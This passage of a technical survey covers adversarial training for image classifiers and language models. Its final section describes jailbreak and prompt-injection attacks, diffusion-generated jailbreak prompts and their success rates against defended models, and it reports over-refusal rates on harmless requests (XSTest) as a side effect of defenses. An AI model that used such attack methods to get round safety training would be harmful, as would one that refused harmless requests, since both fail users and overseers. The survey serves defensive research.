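At α = 2, k is about 4.6 for TRADES and 3.8 for the weighted version. If k had stayed at 4.6, the weighted model's accuracy would have been 20.2%, barely above the original 19.78%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the simulated attacker becoming less selective rather than from the model getting more attacked images right.

Lower confidence alone can cause this. Dividing all of a model's raw output scores by a large constant before converting them into probabilities would leave every answer the same but shrink every margin towards zero. The weights would become nearly equal, and the measured accuracy on the same attacked images would rise from 19.78% to almost 53.38%, even though a real attacker looking for errors would still find just as many.

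Zeng and colleagues also tried a different selection rule, in which the attacker chose the weights that maximised the loss within a set distance of uniform. The weighted model had a lower loss at every distance they tried, but lower confidence also reduces the loss on wrong answers.

The gain for TRADES almost disappeared under a different attack. In an appendix, Zeng and colleagues replaced cross-entropy in PGD with a margin loss, so that the attack directly raised the score of the strongest wrong class relative to the correct one. Against an attacker with α = 1, the TRADES model scored 25.64% and the weighted version 25.70%, compared with a three-point gain under the original attack. Under uniform attack, the weighted version was slightly worse, at 48.95% against 49.50%. For ordinary adversarial training, a gain of about 0.9 points remained at α = 1.

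### GAIRAT under stronger attacks

A related method, GAIRAT, went through more independent testing. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced it, was concerned with limited model capacity, not with selective attackers. Networks that can fit every clean training image still fail to fit all the attacked ones, so GAIRAT concentrates on images close to the decision boundary. It estimates an image's distance from the boundary by κ, the smallest number of PGD steps that fools the model, out of a maximum K. The weight is

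$$\omega=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

and training then rescales the weights to average 1. (This λ is unrelated to the one in TRADES.) The paper describes this function as heuristic. With K = 10 and λ = −1, the weight before rescaling is almost 1 for an image that the model already misclassifies, 0.12 for one that falls after five steps, and about 0.000006 for one that survives all ten. Gao and colleagues found that about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had weights below 0.2.

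GAIRAT, a method meant to improve on ordinary adversarial training, had a reported robust accuracy of 53.76% under PGD, compared with 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the model's raw output scores by ten while generating the attack, and GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 43.89%. They had retrained the model themselves, so the training run may account for some of the difference. The same change made the attack weaker against ordinary adversarial training, whose accuracy rose to 52.61%. GAIRAT was therefore less robust than ordinary adversarial training when each model was judged by whichever of the two attacks lowered its accuracy more.

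Hitaj and colleagues attribute the original result to gradient masking, in which the gradients no longer guide PGD towards successful attacks. Running PGD for longer does not solve this, and 200 steps had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

Researchers now usually check for such problems with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and one uses only the model's answers to queries. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Gao and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10 models and obtained these accuracies in per cent:

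| Training | PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.16 | 48.57 | 2.59 |
| GAIRAT | 56.29 | 32.57 | 23.72 |

GAIRAT did better than ordinary training against the attack used in training and much worse against the others. Using PGD to estimate accuracy under AutoAttack would have given a figure that was too high by less than three percentage points for ordinary training and by almost 24 for GAIRAT.

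The weights of Zeng and colleagues had the same problem to a lesser degree. Sow and colleagues measured 40.9% accuracy under AutoAttack for Zeng's method and 45.22% for ordinary adversarial training, although the two were almost equal under PGD. In *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022) tested a larger network on 1,000 images and found 40.6% for Zeng's method and 48.0% for ordinary adversarial training.

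### Why a wrong guess can make things worse

A network has limited capacity, so making it more robust on heavily weighted inputs may reduce its robustness on others. The hypothetical classifier from earlier had an error rate under the training attack of 0.08 on safe inputs and 0.78 on fragile ones. Suppose weighting lowers the error rate on fragile inputs to 0.70 but raises it to 0.20 on safe ones. If 70% of attacks are on fragile inputs, the risk falls from 0.57 to 0.55. If attackers choose inputs in their natural proportions, it rises from 0.22 to 0.30. In this example, the weights reduce the risk only if more than 60% of attacks are on fragile inputs.

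Experiments suggest that weighted adversarial training can severely reduce robustness. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) compared margins in the raw output scores of models trained on CIFAR-10. After ordinary adversarial training, the training images formed two groups, one with large margins and one with margins near zero. After weighted training, there was a single group near zero. Weighting had reduced the margins of the easy images without increasing those of the difficult ones, and a stronger attack could then fool the model on both.

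An image that is safe from one attack may be vulnerable to another. Gao and colleagues ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by vulnerability to PGD and to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a margin loss. The 10,000 most vulnerable images were not the same for both. Weights based on PGD are therefore too low for some images that are vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Even for a single attack, the number of steps it needs to fool the model is an unreliable measure of vulnerability. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which PGD got stuck after 14 steps and still had not fooled the model after 50. A version with momentum and a better choice of step size succeeded on its 15th step. GAIRAT would have classed this image as safe and given it almost no weight.

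These failures widen the gap between the measured loss and the real risk. The weights make the model look more robust to the training attack, while its robustness declines on the inputs and attacks neglected in training.

### Later weighting methods

In their method, MAIL, Wang and colleagues replaced the step count with a margin much like the one Zeng and colleagues use, and used an S-shaped function to convert the margin into a weight. MAIL did not reliably solve the problem. Kanai and colleagues measured 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack for MAIL and 48.0% for ordinary adversarial training. Sow and colleagues also found MAIL worse, but by only about one point, and Holtz and colleagues found it four points better than ordinary training.

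Gao and colleagues proposed local reweighting, which compares different attacks on the same image instead of comparing images with each other. Training generates a PGD and a Carlini–Wagner version of each image and gives more weight to whichever fools the model more. If the two weights add up to less than a set minimum, the clean image receives the difference, so no image drops out of training. Under AutoAttack, this method scored 48.60%, indistinguishable from ordinary training's 48.57%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is minor and attribute this to AutoAttack's use of attacks that training had not simulated.

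The doubly robust method of Sow and colleagues derives its weights from a worst case. It looks for the weights that maximise the loss, minus a penalty r times their Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights. The solution is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/r}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/r}}$$

With cross-entropy and r = 1, each weight is inversely proportional to the probability the model gives the correct class, so an image with a probability of 0.1 counts nine times as much as one with 0.9. A very large r makes the weights nearly equal again. This method replaces an arbitrary weighting function with a stated assumption about how selective attackers are, but the engineer still has to choose r without data on attackers.

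In *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) weight each training example by the product of two measures, plus a constant that keeps the weight from getting too small. One measure is high when the model has little confidence in the correct class of the clean image, and the other is high when the attack changes the model's predictions a lot. Using only the confidence measure raised accuracy under PGD from 51.58% to 54.50% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 47.92% to 45.48%. The full formula avoided this drop, and combining it with TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.32% to 51.03%.

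Holtz and colleagues train a small second network to set the weights, and judge it by the main model's loss on attacked validation images. This ties the weights to measured performance, but the validation loss counts all images equally, so the method does not learn which images attackers prefer. They also found that knowing the weights did not help an attacker. A small network was 57.3% accurate when the attack's objective included the weights and 56.2% accurate under plain PGD. But the test covered only how an attacker alters images, not which images it chooses.

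All of these results are from 2021 to 2023, and the absolute scores are now of historical interest. Kanai and colleagues had already reached 60.9% under AutoAttack in 2022 by adding a million generated training images. Comparisons within a paper are more informative, because its models share most of their training set-up. The table shows how each method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed from that of ordinary adversarial training in the same paper, in percentage points:

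| Method | Tested by | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | Gao and colleagues | +5.1 | −16.0 |
| Weights of Zeng and colleagues | Sow and colleagues | +0.2 | −4.3 |
| MAIL | Fakorede and colleagues | +3.7 | −3.7 |
| Local reweighting | Gao and colleagues | +1.9 | 0.0 |
| Doubly robust | Sow and colleagues | +8.4 | +0.4 |
| Vulnerability-aware | Fakorede and colleagues | +4.8 | +0.3 |
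| Learned weights | Holtz and colleagues | +5.2 | +3.4 |

In every case, the results are better under PGD than under AutoAttack. The later methods mostly avoid the damage that the earlier ones cause, but only the learned weights clearly perform better than ordinary training.

Kanai and colleagues conclude that weighting cross-entropy is a poor way to help difficult images. For the images with the smallest margins, they instead use a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. In a simplified model of training, they prove that this loss eventually produces margins twice as large as cross-entropy does, whatever the weights. On CIFAR-10, the new loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 49.4%.

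The accuracies in the table are for attackers who take images in their natural proportions, so they could miss a benefit against selective attackers. Sow and colleagues tested for this by measuring accuracy on the weakest 30% of classes. Their method raised it from 28.35% to 40.13%, a much larger gain than in average accuracy. But they used PGD for this test, and even GAIRAT reached 37.45% under it. GAIRAT's average accuracy under AutoAttack in the same experiments was four points below that of ordinary training, so the gains on weak classes may not hold under a stronger attack either.

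## Experiments on image classifiers facing attacks absent from training

Even when attackers don't choose which inputs to change, the training loss can underestimate risk for three reasons. The training attack may miss harmful changes, the weights may overfit the training sample, and real attackers may make changes outside the threat model S. Experiments on image classifiers have measured each of these errors separately.

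### A model that weakens its own attack

Early adversarial training on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, used single-step attacks to save computation. A single-step attack computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full distance ε:

$$x'=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y_{LL})\big)$$

Here y_LL is the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and the minus sign means that the step moves the image towards that wrong class. The attack works well only if the loss is roughly linear over the whole step.

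Training can lower the loss on such attacks in two ways. The model can become robust, so that no permitted change causes a high loss, or the loss surface can become sharply curved near each image, so that the gradient points in a useless direction while harmful changes remain nearby. Tramèr and colleagues call the second a degenerate minimum. The training loss is low in both cases, so an engineer can't use it to tell which one has occurred.

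They found the degenerate outcome in an Inception v3 network that other researchers had trained on single-step attacks with ε = 16. These were the error rates in per cent:

| Attack | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Single-step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| Single-step, generated on Inception v4 | 43.8 | 36.3 |
| Two-step | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| Random step, then single-step | 80.0 | 64.8 |

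Attacks transferred from Inception v4 caused more errors in the adversarially trained network than attacks that used the network's own gradient. The undefended network showed the opposite pattern, which is expected because knowing the weights should help an attacker.

The last row shows that a simple attack is enough to expose the problem. The attacker moves each pixel by ε/2 in a random direction, computes one gradient at the new point, and uses the rest of ε for a step along that gradient. This attack also beat the two-step attack, so a random first step worked better on this network than a gradient step. Since the random-step attack stays inside S, the search term R_S − R_A was at least 38 percentage points.

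The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the undefended network's, so the loss had not simply become flat around the images. Images attacked using the trained network's gradients also fooled other networks less often, so the network had not just learned to recognise the attack. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of these images, compared with 39.2% of those generated on the undefended Inception v3.

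Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) report an even more extreme case on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*. A network trained on single-step attacks was 79.86% accurate under a single-step attack but 0.12% accurate under PGD with 20 steps.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, call this kind of failure catastrophic overfitting and point out that it is easy to detect by running a stronger attack on the training images. Single-step training can also avoid it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes a single-step method that showed no sign of it in 200 passes through CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at ε = 8 and ε = 16.

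### Attacks generated on other models

Ensemble adversarial training avoids this problem by taking some of its training attacks from other networks with fixed weights. For each batch, the algorithm randomly picks the current model or one of the fixed networks and replaces half of the images with attacks generated on that network. The model can lower its loss on attacks from the fixed networks only by classifying them better.

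Tramèr and colleagues tested the resulting models with 20 attacks generated on networks that had played no part in training. The last column gives the error rate in per cent under the most harmful of the 20:

| Network | Source of training attacks | No attack | Own single-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None (undefended) | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3 | Itself | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
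| Inception v3 | Itself and two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3 | Itself and three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself and two fixed networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

When the networks trained only on their own attacks, their error rate under those attacks was 13 to 14 points lower than under the worst transferred attack. Adding attacks from two fixed networks to the training reduced the difference to four points for Inception v3 and one point for Inception ResNet v2. With three fixed networks, the model trained on fewer of its own attacks, and its error rate under its own attack overestimated the error rate under the worst transferred attack.

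The close match holds only for attackers who don't know the weights. Under white-box attacks with a random step or several steps, the new models did about as badly as the old ones.

Even when attackers lack the weights, a model with high average accuracy can do badly under particular attacks. Tramèr and colleagues entered their model in a 2017 competition that ranked defences by their average accuracy over all submitted attacks. After it won the first round, they published it, which let later entrants design attacks with full knowledge of the model. The defence that won the final averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell as low as 11.8% under some attacks. Another entry, which altered images at random before passing them to the published model, stayed above 53% under every attack. Which of these two defences is safer depends on how often attackers would use the attacks that defeat the winner.

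### Training on a distribution of changes

A single attack algorithm tends to return similar changes each time it runs. Dong and colleagues therefore train on a whole distribution of changes around each image, a method they call adversarial distributional training. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{p_i}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_i}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p_i)\Big\}$$

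where p_i is a distribution over the permitted changes δ to image i. H is its entropy, the average of −ln p_i, which is larger for distributions that are more spread out. Without the entropy term, the best p_i would put all its probability on the worst change, and the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training.

In the simplest version, the change to each pixel is ε tanh(μ + σr), where r is drawn from a standard normal distribution and tanh keeps the change within ε. Seven steps of gradient ascent adjust μ and σ for every pixel. Each step averages over five random samples, so the search takes about five times as long as PGD with the same number of steps. Two faster versions train a second network to propose the distributions.

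The sampled changes varied more than those from repeated PGD runs, with an average distance between them of 1.95 compared with 1.56. On CIFAR-10, the share of images classified correctly under every white-box attack in the test rose from 48.26% to 50.56%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

There is little reason to think that the learned distribution resembles any real attacker's. If p_i could take any form, the solution would be

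$$p_i(\delta)\propto e^{\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i)/\lambda}$$

which depends only on the model's loss and on λ. With the λ = 0.01 that Dong and colleagues used, a change whose loss is higher by 0.1 has a density about 22,000 times as high. A crude attacker who crops or blurs images would not produce this distribution. A skilled attacker with the weights would just use the worst change found. Dong and colleagues did compare several values of λ, but they judged them by accuracy under standard attack algorithms, and they limit their claims to attacks within the training threat model.

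The simplest version has an exact formula for its density, so an engineer who knew how real attackers distribute small pixel changes could in principle calculate importance weights. But with so many pixels, the weights would probably vary too much to be useful.

### Robust overfitting

An experiment has to use the same attack on training and test images to isolate the effect of fitting. Rice and colleagues did this with a large CIFAR-10 network, which they trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on ten-step PGD with ε = 8. They divided the learning rate, which scales the weight updates, by ten at epochs 100 and 150.

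The error rate on attacked test images reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error rate on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. The fitting term R_A − L̂ therefore grew by more than eight points. Neither the training log nor tests on clean images would have revealed this growth, because the error rate on clean test images also fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

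The same thing happened on other data sets, as these error rates on attacked test images show:

| Data set | ε | Lowest during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The final ImageNet figure is unreliable because the error rate varied by about nine points over the last epochs. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the problem on CIFAR-10 is worse for larger ε and fairly mild at ε = 2.

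No attack on the training images, however strong, can reveal robust overfitting. An engineer needs held-out images to detect it, and can then use early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the epoch with the lowest held-out error. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this purpose and trained a smaller network on the rest. The weights they selected had a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best epoch. The held-out error is also a much better estimate of R_A than the training loss. However, with 1,000 images its standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and choosing the lowest of many measured errors tends to make the estimate slightly too low.

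Differences in stopping time had also distorted comparisons between training methods. The reported error rate of 43.4% for TRADES came from weights saved soon after the learning rate fell, and it rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues ran the method to the end. Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping had an error rate of 42.3% under the same kind of attack. The advantage of adversarial distributional training under PGD with 100 steps also shrank, from 2.3 points in the original comparison to 0.8 when Dong and colleagues gave both methods early stopping, better-tuned weight decay and a slightly larger network.

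Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies, such as penalising large weights, masking parts of images and blending pairs of images, but none worked better than early stopping alone. The one clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which lowered the error rate to 40.2%.

More recent methods lose very little robustness late in training. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares methods on CIFAR-10, and two of them ended training within 0.3 points of their best accuracy under AutoAttack, which was about 51% on a small network. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports no robust overfitting for a method that replaces cross-entropy in the attack with an objective tied directly to classification errors.

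The training loss can be inaccurate even when test error is stable, because the error on training images can be far lower. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) measures this difference by subtracting robust accuracy on test images from robust accuracy on training images under the same attack. When researchers publish only the best and final test scores, readers can't calculate the difference.

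### Rotated digits and other new kinds of change

Held-out images and stronger attacks can't correct for changes that the defender never considered. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on handwritten digits to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.3. Rotating each digit by 20 degrees caused errors on fewer than 5% of the digits, but when they then ran a gradient attack within the 0.3 limit, accuracy fell to 65%. When they also flipped five random pixels in each image, it fell below 50%.

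They got the same results from an ordinary network that rounded every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. Only 6% of the pixels in an average digit lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so a change of 0.3 can change few of the rounded pixels. Under the pixel attack alone, this network had an error rate of at most 11.4%. A network can therefore score well within one threat model by using a method that works only within that threat model.

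Dai and colleagues tested whether training can do better against attacks it doesn't include. Their method, variation regularisation, penalises the variation that appears in their bound, measured here on the model's raw output scores. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network on pixel changes of up to 8 and then gave the attacker one extra kind of change at a time, in addition to those used in training. These were the accuracies in per cent:

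| Changes allowed | Ordinary adversarial training | With variation regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.83 | 72.91 |
| Pixel changes up to 8 (as in training) | 47.47 | 48.84 |
| Pixel changes up to 12 | 28.09 | 33.69 |
| Pixel changes limited by their overall (Euclidean) size | 24.94 | 24.38 |
| Small spatial distortions | 4.38 | 18.62 |
| Recolouring | 47.47 | 48.84 |
| Any of these | 2.48 | 12.59 |

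For an attacker who can use any of these changes, the measured threat-model term R_T − R_S falls only from 45 points after ordinary training to 36 after regularisation, which also lowered accuracy on clean images by ten points. Recolouring added nothing to the pixel attack, while spatial distortions defeated the ordinary model almost completely. A defender could not have used the training loss to predict which of the two was the greater threat.

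A wider network scored higher than the small one on the training threat model, at 49.86%, but lower against the attacker who could use any of the changes, at 1.10%.

The choice of threat model in training mattered more. Dai and colleagues also used perceptual adversarial training, which limits how different a changed image can look from the original, as measured by another neural network. With a moderate limit and variation regularisation, a larger network was 24.9% accurate against a similar combination of attacks and 85.1% accurate on clean images. Without the regularisation, it was 2.1% accurate against the same combination.

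### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

Real attackers invent new techniques. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, cite advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads. To imitate this, the researchers trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with attacks that a defender was not supposed to use in training. These included elastic warping, simulated fog and snow, and changes to the compressed form of an image. An optimiser searched for the most harmful version of each attack.

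The score for an attack A adds up a model's accuracy at six attack strengths and compares the total with the best that adversarial training against A itself achieved:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{best}}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

For models trained on pixel changes of up to ε, the results were:

| ε in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score, pixel changes | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
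|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to ε = 4, training on pixel changes also helps against the unforeseen attacks. From ε = 8 to ε = 16, the score on pixel changes rises while the score on unforeseen attacks falls. Selecting a model by its score on pixel changes would favor ε = 16, even though the model with ε = 4 does better on both clean images and unforeseen attacks. Adding a fixed safety margin to the training loss would not fix this, because the error in the risk estimate varies between models.

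Training on changes limited by their overall size raised the mean unforeseen score to 50.7. Training on both kinds of change raised it to 50.9 and took twice as much computation. AugMix, which trains on images altered by random mixtures of ordinary edits, without any attacks, raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

In a 2023 revision under the same title, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the benchmark to the full ImageNet and replaced the score with the average accuracy over eight attacks. They present this average as a model of the attackers a system will meet, each equally likely to use any of the eight. The benchmark therefore fixes one particular Q, in which attackers take images as they come, pick a technique at random and search for the worst change of that kind. These are some of the accuracies in per cent:

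| Network | Adversarial training | No attack | Pixel changes up to 4 | Eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Pixel changes up to 8 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base | Pixel changes up to 4 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | None | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |

The large ConvNeXt network, which had no adversarial training, misclassified every image under the pixel attack but was almost twice as accurate as the adversarially trained ResNet-50 under the unforeseen attacks. This doesn't show that adversarial training is useless, because ConvNeXt is newer, much larger and trained on more data, and adversarial training did help among the ResNet-50 models.

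The equal mix is arbitrary, and the results depend heavily on it. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base was 47.9% accurate under an attack that overlays a wood-grain pattern and 2.5% under one that overlays coloured polygons. If every attacker used the polygons, the average of 22.3% would be almost nine times the model's actual accuracy. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) notes that researchers still understand little about which new attacks a given defence will withstand.

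### Scores as of 2026

Robust accuracy on known threat models has risen considerably since the early experiments. In his July 2026 survey of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, Bunzel reports that the best accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 is 75.28%. Mądry and colleagues' network had scored 45.8% under a weaker attack. The best results on the other datasets are 62.12% on ImageNet at ε = 4 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024.

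All these figures are for small pixel changes, and Bunzel cautions that other threat models may give different results. The highest accuracy Kaufmann and colleagues list for the eight unforeseen attacks is 27.7%, for DINOv2, a large vision model that had not been adversarially trained.

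## Experiments on language models trained against generated attacks

An attack on an image classifier usually starts from a real image with a correct label. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse, and the user can write any prompt. The harmful response makes the prompt an attack, even if the prompt is unlike the requests in the training data.

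No small set of changes S(x) around a request contains all the plausible attacks. For example, translating a request into Zulu changes every word but keeps its meaning. If the threat model instead allows every possible prompt, the worst-case risk depends only on whether some prompt works, and for an undefended model one nearly always does. Hu and colleagues (2026) got harmful answers to all 100 test requests from each of two undefended models with only five kinds of attack.

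Prompt injection is closer to classification, because the right response is the one the model would have given without the injected text.

### Covering the prompts and searching around them

Hu and colleagues blame the weaknesses of adversarially trained language models on two errors: poor coverage of natural prompts and an incomplete search around each prompt. Earlier methods worked mainly on the second error. They perturbed the embeddings of a fixed list of harmful requests.

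To improve the coverage, Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text gradually instead of writing from left to right as most language models do. Most language models learn which responses are likely for a given prompt, but a diffusion language model learns prompts and responses together, so it can also propose prompts that fit a given response. For each of 100 harmful requests, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers from the model they wanted to protect.

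They then ran continuous adversarial training, the embedding method, on these 1,600 prompts. For a prompt x, a harmful response y and a refusal r, the search looks for the change δ to the embeddings that most favours the harmful response:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\Big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\Big]$$

Training adjusts the weights to lower this quantity, while a penalty keeps the model's answers to ordinary chat close to the original ones. Hu and colleagues call the combination distributional adversarial training. They put no practical limit on the size of δ and stop the search after 20 steps on the smaller of their two models. The training threat model is therefore whatever the search can reach in 20 steps, and R_S, the worst-case risk within it, has no clear meaning without the search algorithm.

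Training on perturbed embeddings does not obviously help against attacks written in real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves an upper bound on the error under attack for linear transformers, a much simplified kind of language model. The bound falls as training allows larger perturbations. Results on full-size models are mixed. Chen and colleagues tried embedding perturbations as a defense against prompt injection and did not find them effective.

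### What the fidelity bound covers

Hu and colleagues prove that the diffusion model can stand in for natural text if it imitates natural prompts well. Let R_nat be the expected worst-case loss over natural prompts that go with harmful responses, and R_diff the same quantity with prompts from the diffusion model. Then

$$|R_{\text{nat}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

The absolute value of the loss is at most M, and ε is the total variation distance between the distributions of natural and generated prompts, averaged over harmful responses. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any one set of prompts under the two distributions. For a single response, replacing one distribution with the other changes the average loss by at most 2M times the distance. Averaging over responses gives the bound 2Mε.

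With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 0.2. If the loss counts errors, it ranges from 0 to 1 rather than −1 to 1, and the same argument gives a limit of 0.1.

The main text defines the population risk over all natural text, but the proof in the appendix restricts it to text with harmful responses. Both versions weight prompts by how often they occur naturally, so neither describes an attacker, who can choose a rare kind of prompt every time.

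Suppose 1% of the natural prompts for each harmful response are in the past tense, and the diffusion model never produces one but is otherwise perfect. Then ε is 0.01, and the two error rates differ by at most one percentage point, but an attacker who writes only in the past tense could still succeed every time.

The bound doesn't quite describe the training either. It assumes that prompts come straight from the diffusion model, whereas Hu and colleagues trained on the most harmful 1.6% of its output. The training loss also has no upper limit unless someone clips it, so M may not exist. To measure ε, a defender would need to know the natural distribution of prompts, which the diffusion model is supposed to approximate. The theorem is a reason to look for better generators, but a defender can't use it to calculate a deployed model's risk.

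### Results on five attacks

Hu and colleagues tested Llama3-8B on 100 harmful requests from a different benchmark. An attack succeeded on a request if any of its attempts drew a harmful answer, as judged by another language model. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded:

| Training | Optimised strings | Prompts revised by another model | Random alterations | Repeated plain request | Diffusion-generated prompts | Any of the five |
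|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Continuous (embeddings) | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| MixAT (embeddings and text attacks) | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Distributional | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

If the continuously trained model had been tested with only the first four attacks, its highest measured failure rate would have been 13%, but the fifth attack succeeded on 88% of the requests. MixAT, the best earlier method, did little better. Distributional training lowered the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 77% to 36%.

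When the model was trained on diffusion-generated prompts without perturbing the embeddings, it remained vulnerable to random alterations. Perturbing the embeddings around a fixed list of requests instead left it vulnerable to diffusion-generated prompts. In both cases, 88% of the requests succeeded under at least one attack. Correcting one of the two errors therefore did not correct the other.

The more often attackers use the fifth method, the more distributional training lowers the risk under attack. Over the other four attacks, the average success rate is 0.043 after continuous training and 0.045 after distributional training. If all five attacks were equally common, the averages would be 0.21 and 0.10.

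These rates are also per request, whereas an operator may need the rate per attempt. The random-alteration attack was allowed 1,000 attempts at each request. Its success on 88% of the requests against the diffusion-only model is consistent with a success rate as low as 0.2% per attempt.

On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of the requests after distributional training, compared with 75% after MixAT and 93% after continuous training. Part of the advantage over continuous training may come from refusing more requests. XSTest measures this tendency with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. The original Qwen model complied with 75% of them, the continuously trained one with 54% and the distributionally trained one with 46%. More refusals can't explain the advantage over MixAT, which complied with only 39%.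 On Llama3-8B, continuous and distributional training both lowered compliance from 66% to 46%.

### More prompts and better prompts

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of diffusion prompts per harmful request. Increasing it from 1 to 16 cut the fifth attack's success rate on Llama3-8B from 54% to 22%. But in the main results, the rate is 32% for a model also trained on 16 prompts per request.

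Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it probably comes from how readily the models refuse. In the experiment on the number of prompts, the models complied with about 40% of the XSTest requests, while the model in the main results complied with 46%. A defender can change how readily a model refuses by adjusting the number of attack steps or the penalty that ties the model to its original behaviour. The fall from 54% to 22% is a fair measure of what the extra prompts add, because compliance stayed about the same throughout that experiment. The 32% is best compared with the other figures in the main table.

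The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 candidates instead of the 16 most effective, the fifth attack succeeded on 61% of the requests. When they trained on a single effective prompt per request, it succeeded on 54%.

### The same generator in training and testing

The fifth attack uses the same sampling method that produced the training prompts. The attack and the sampling method both come from *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* by Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on distributional training. Distributional training's lead over earlier methods was therefore largest on the attack most like its training data. Training an image classifier on an attack also usually helps most against that attack.

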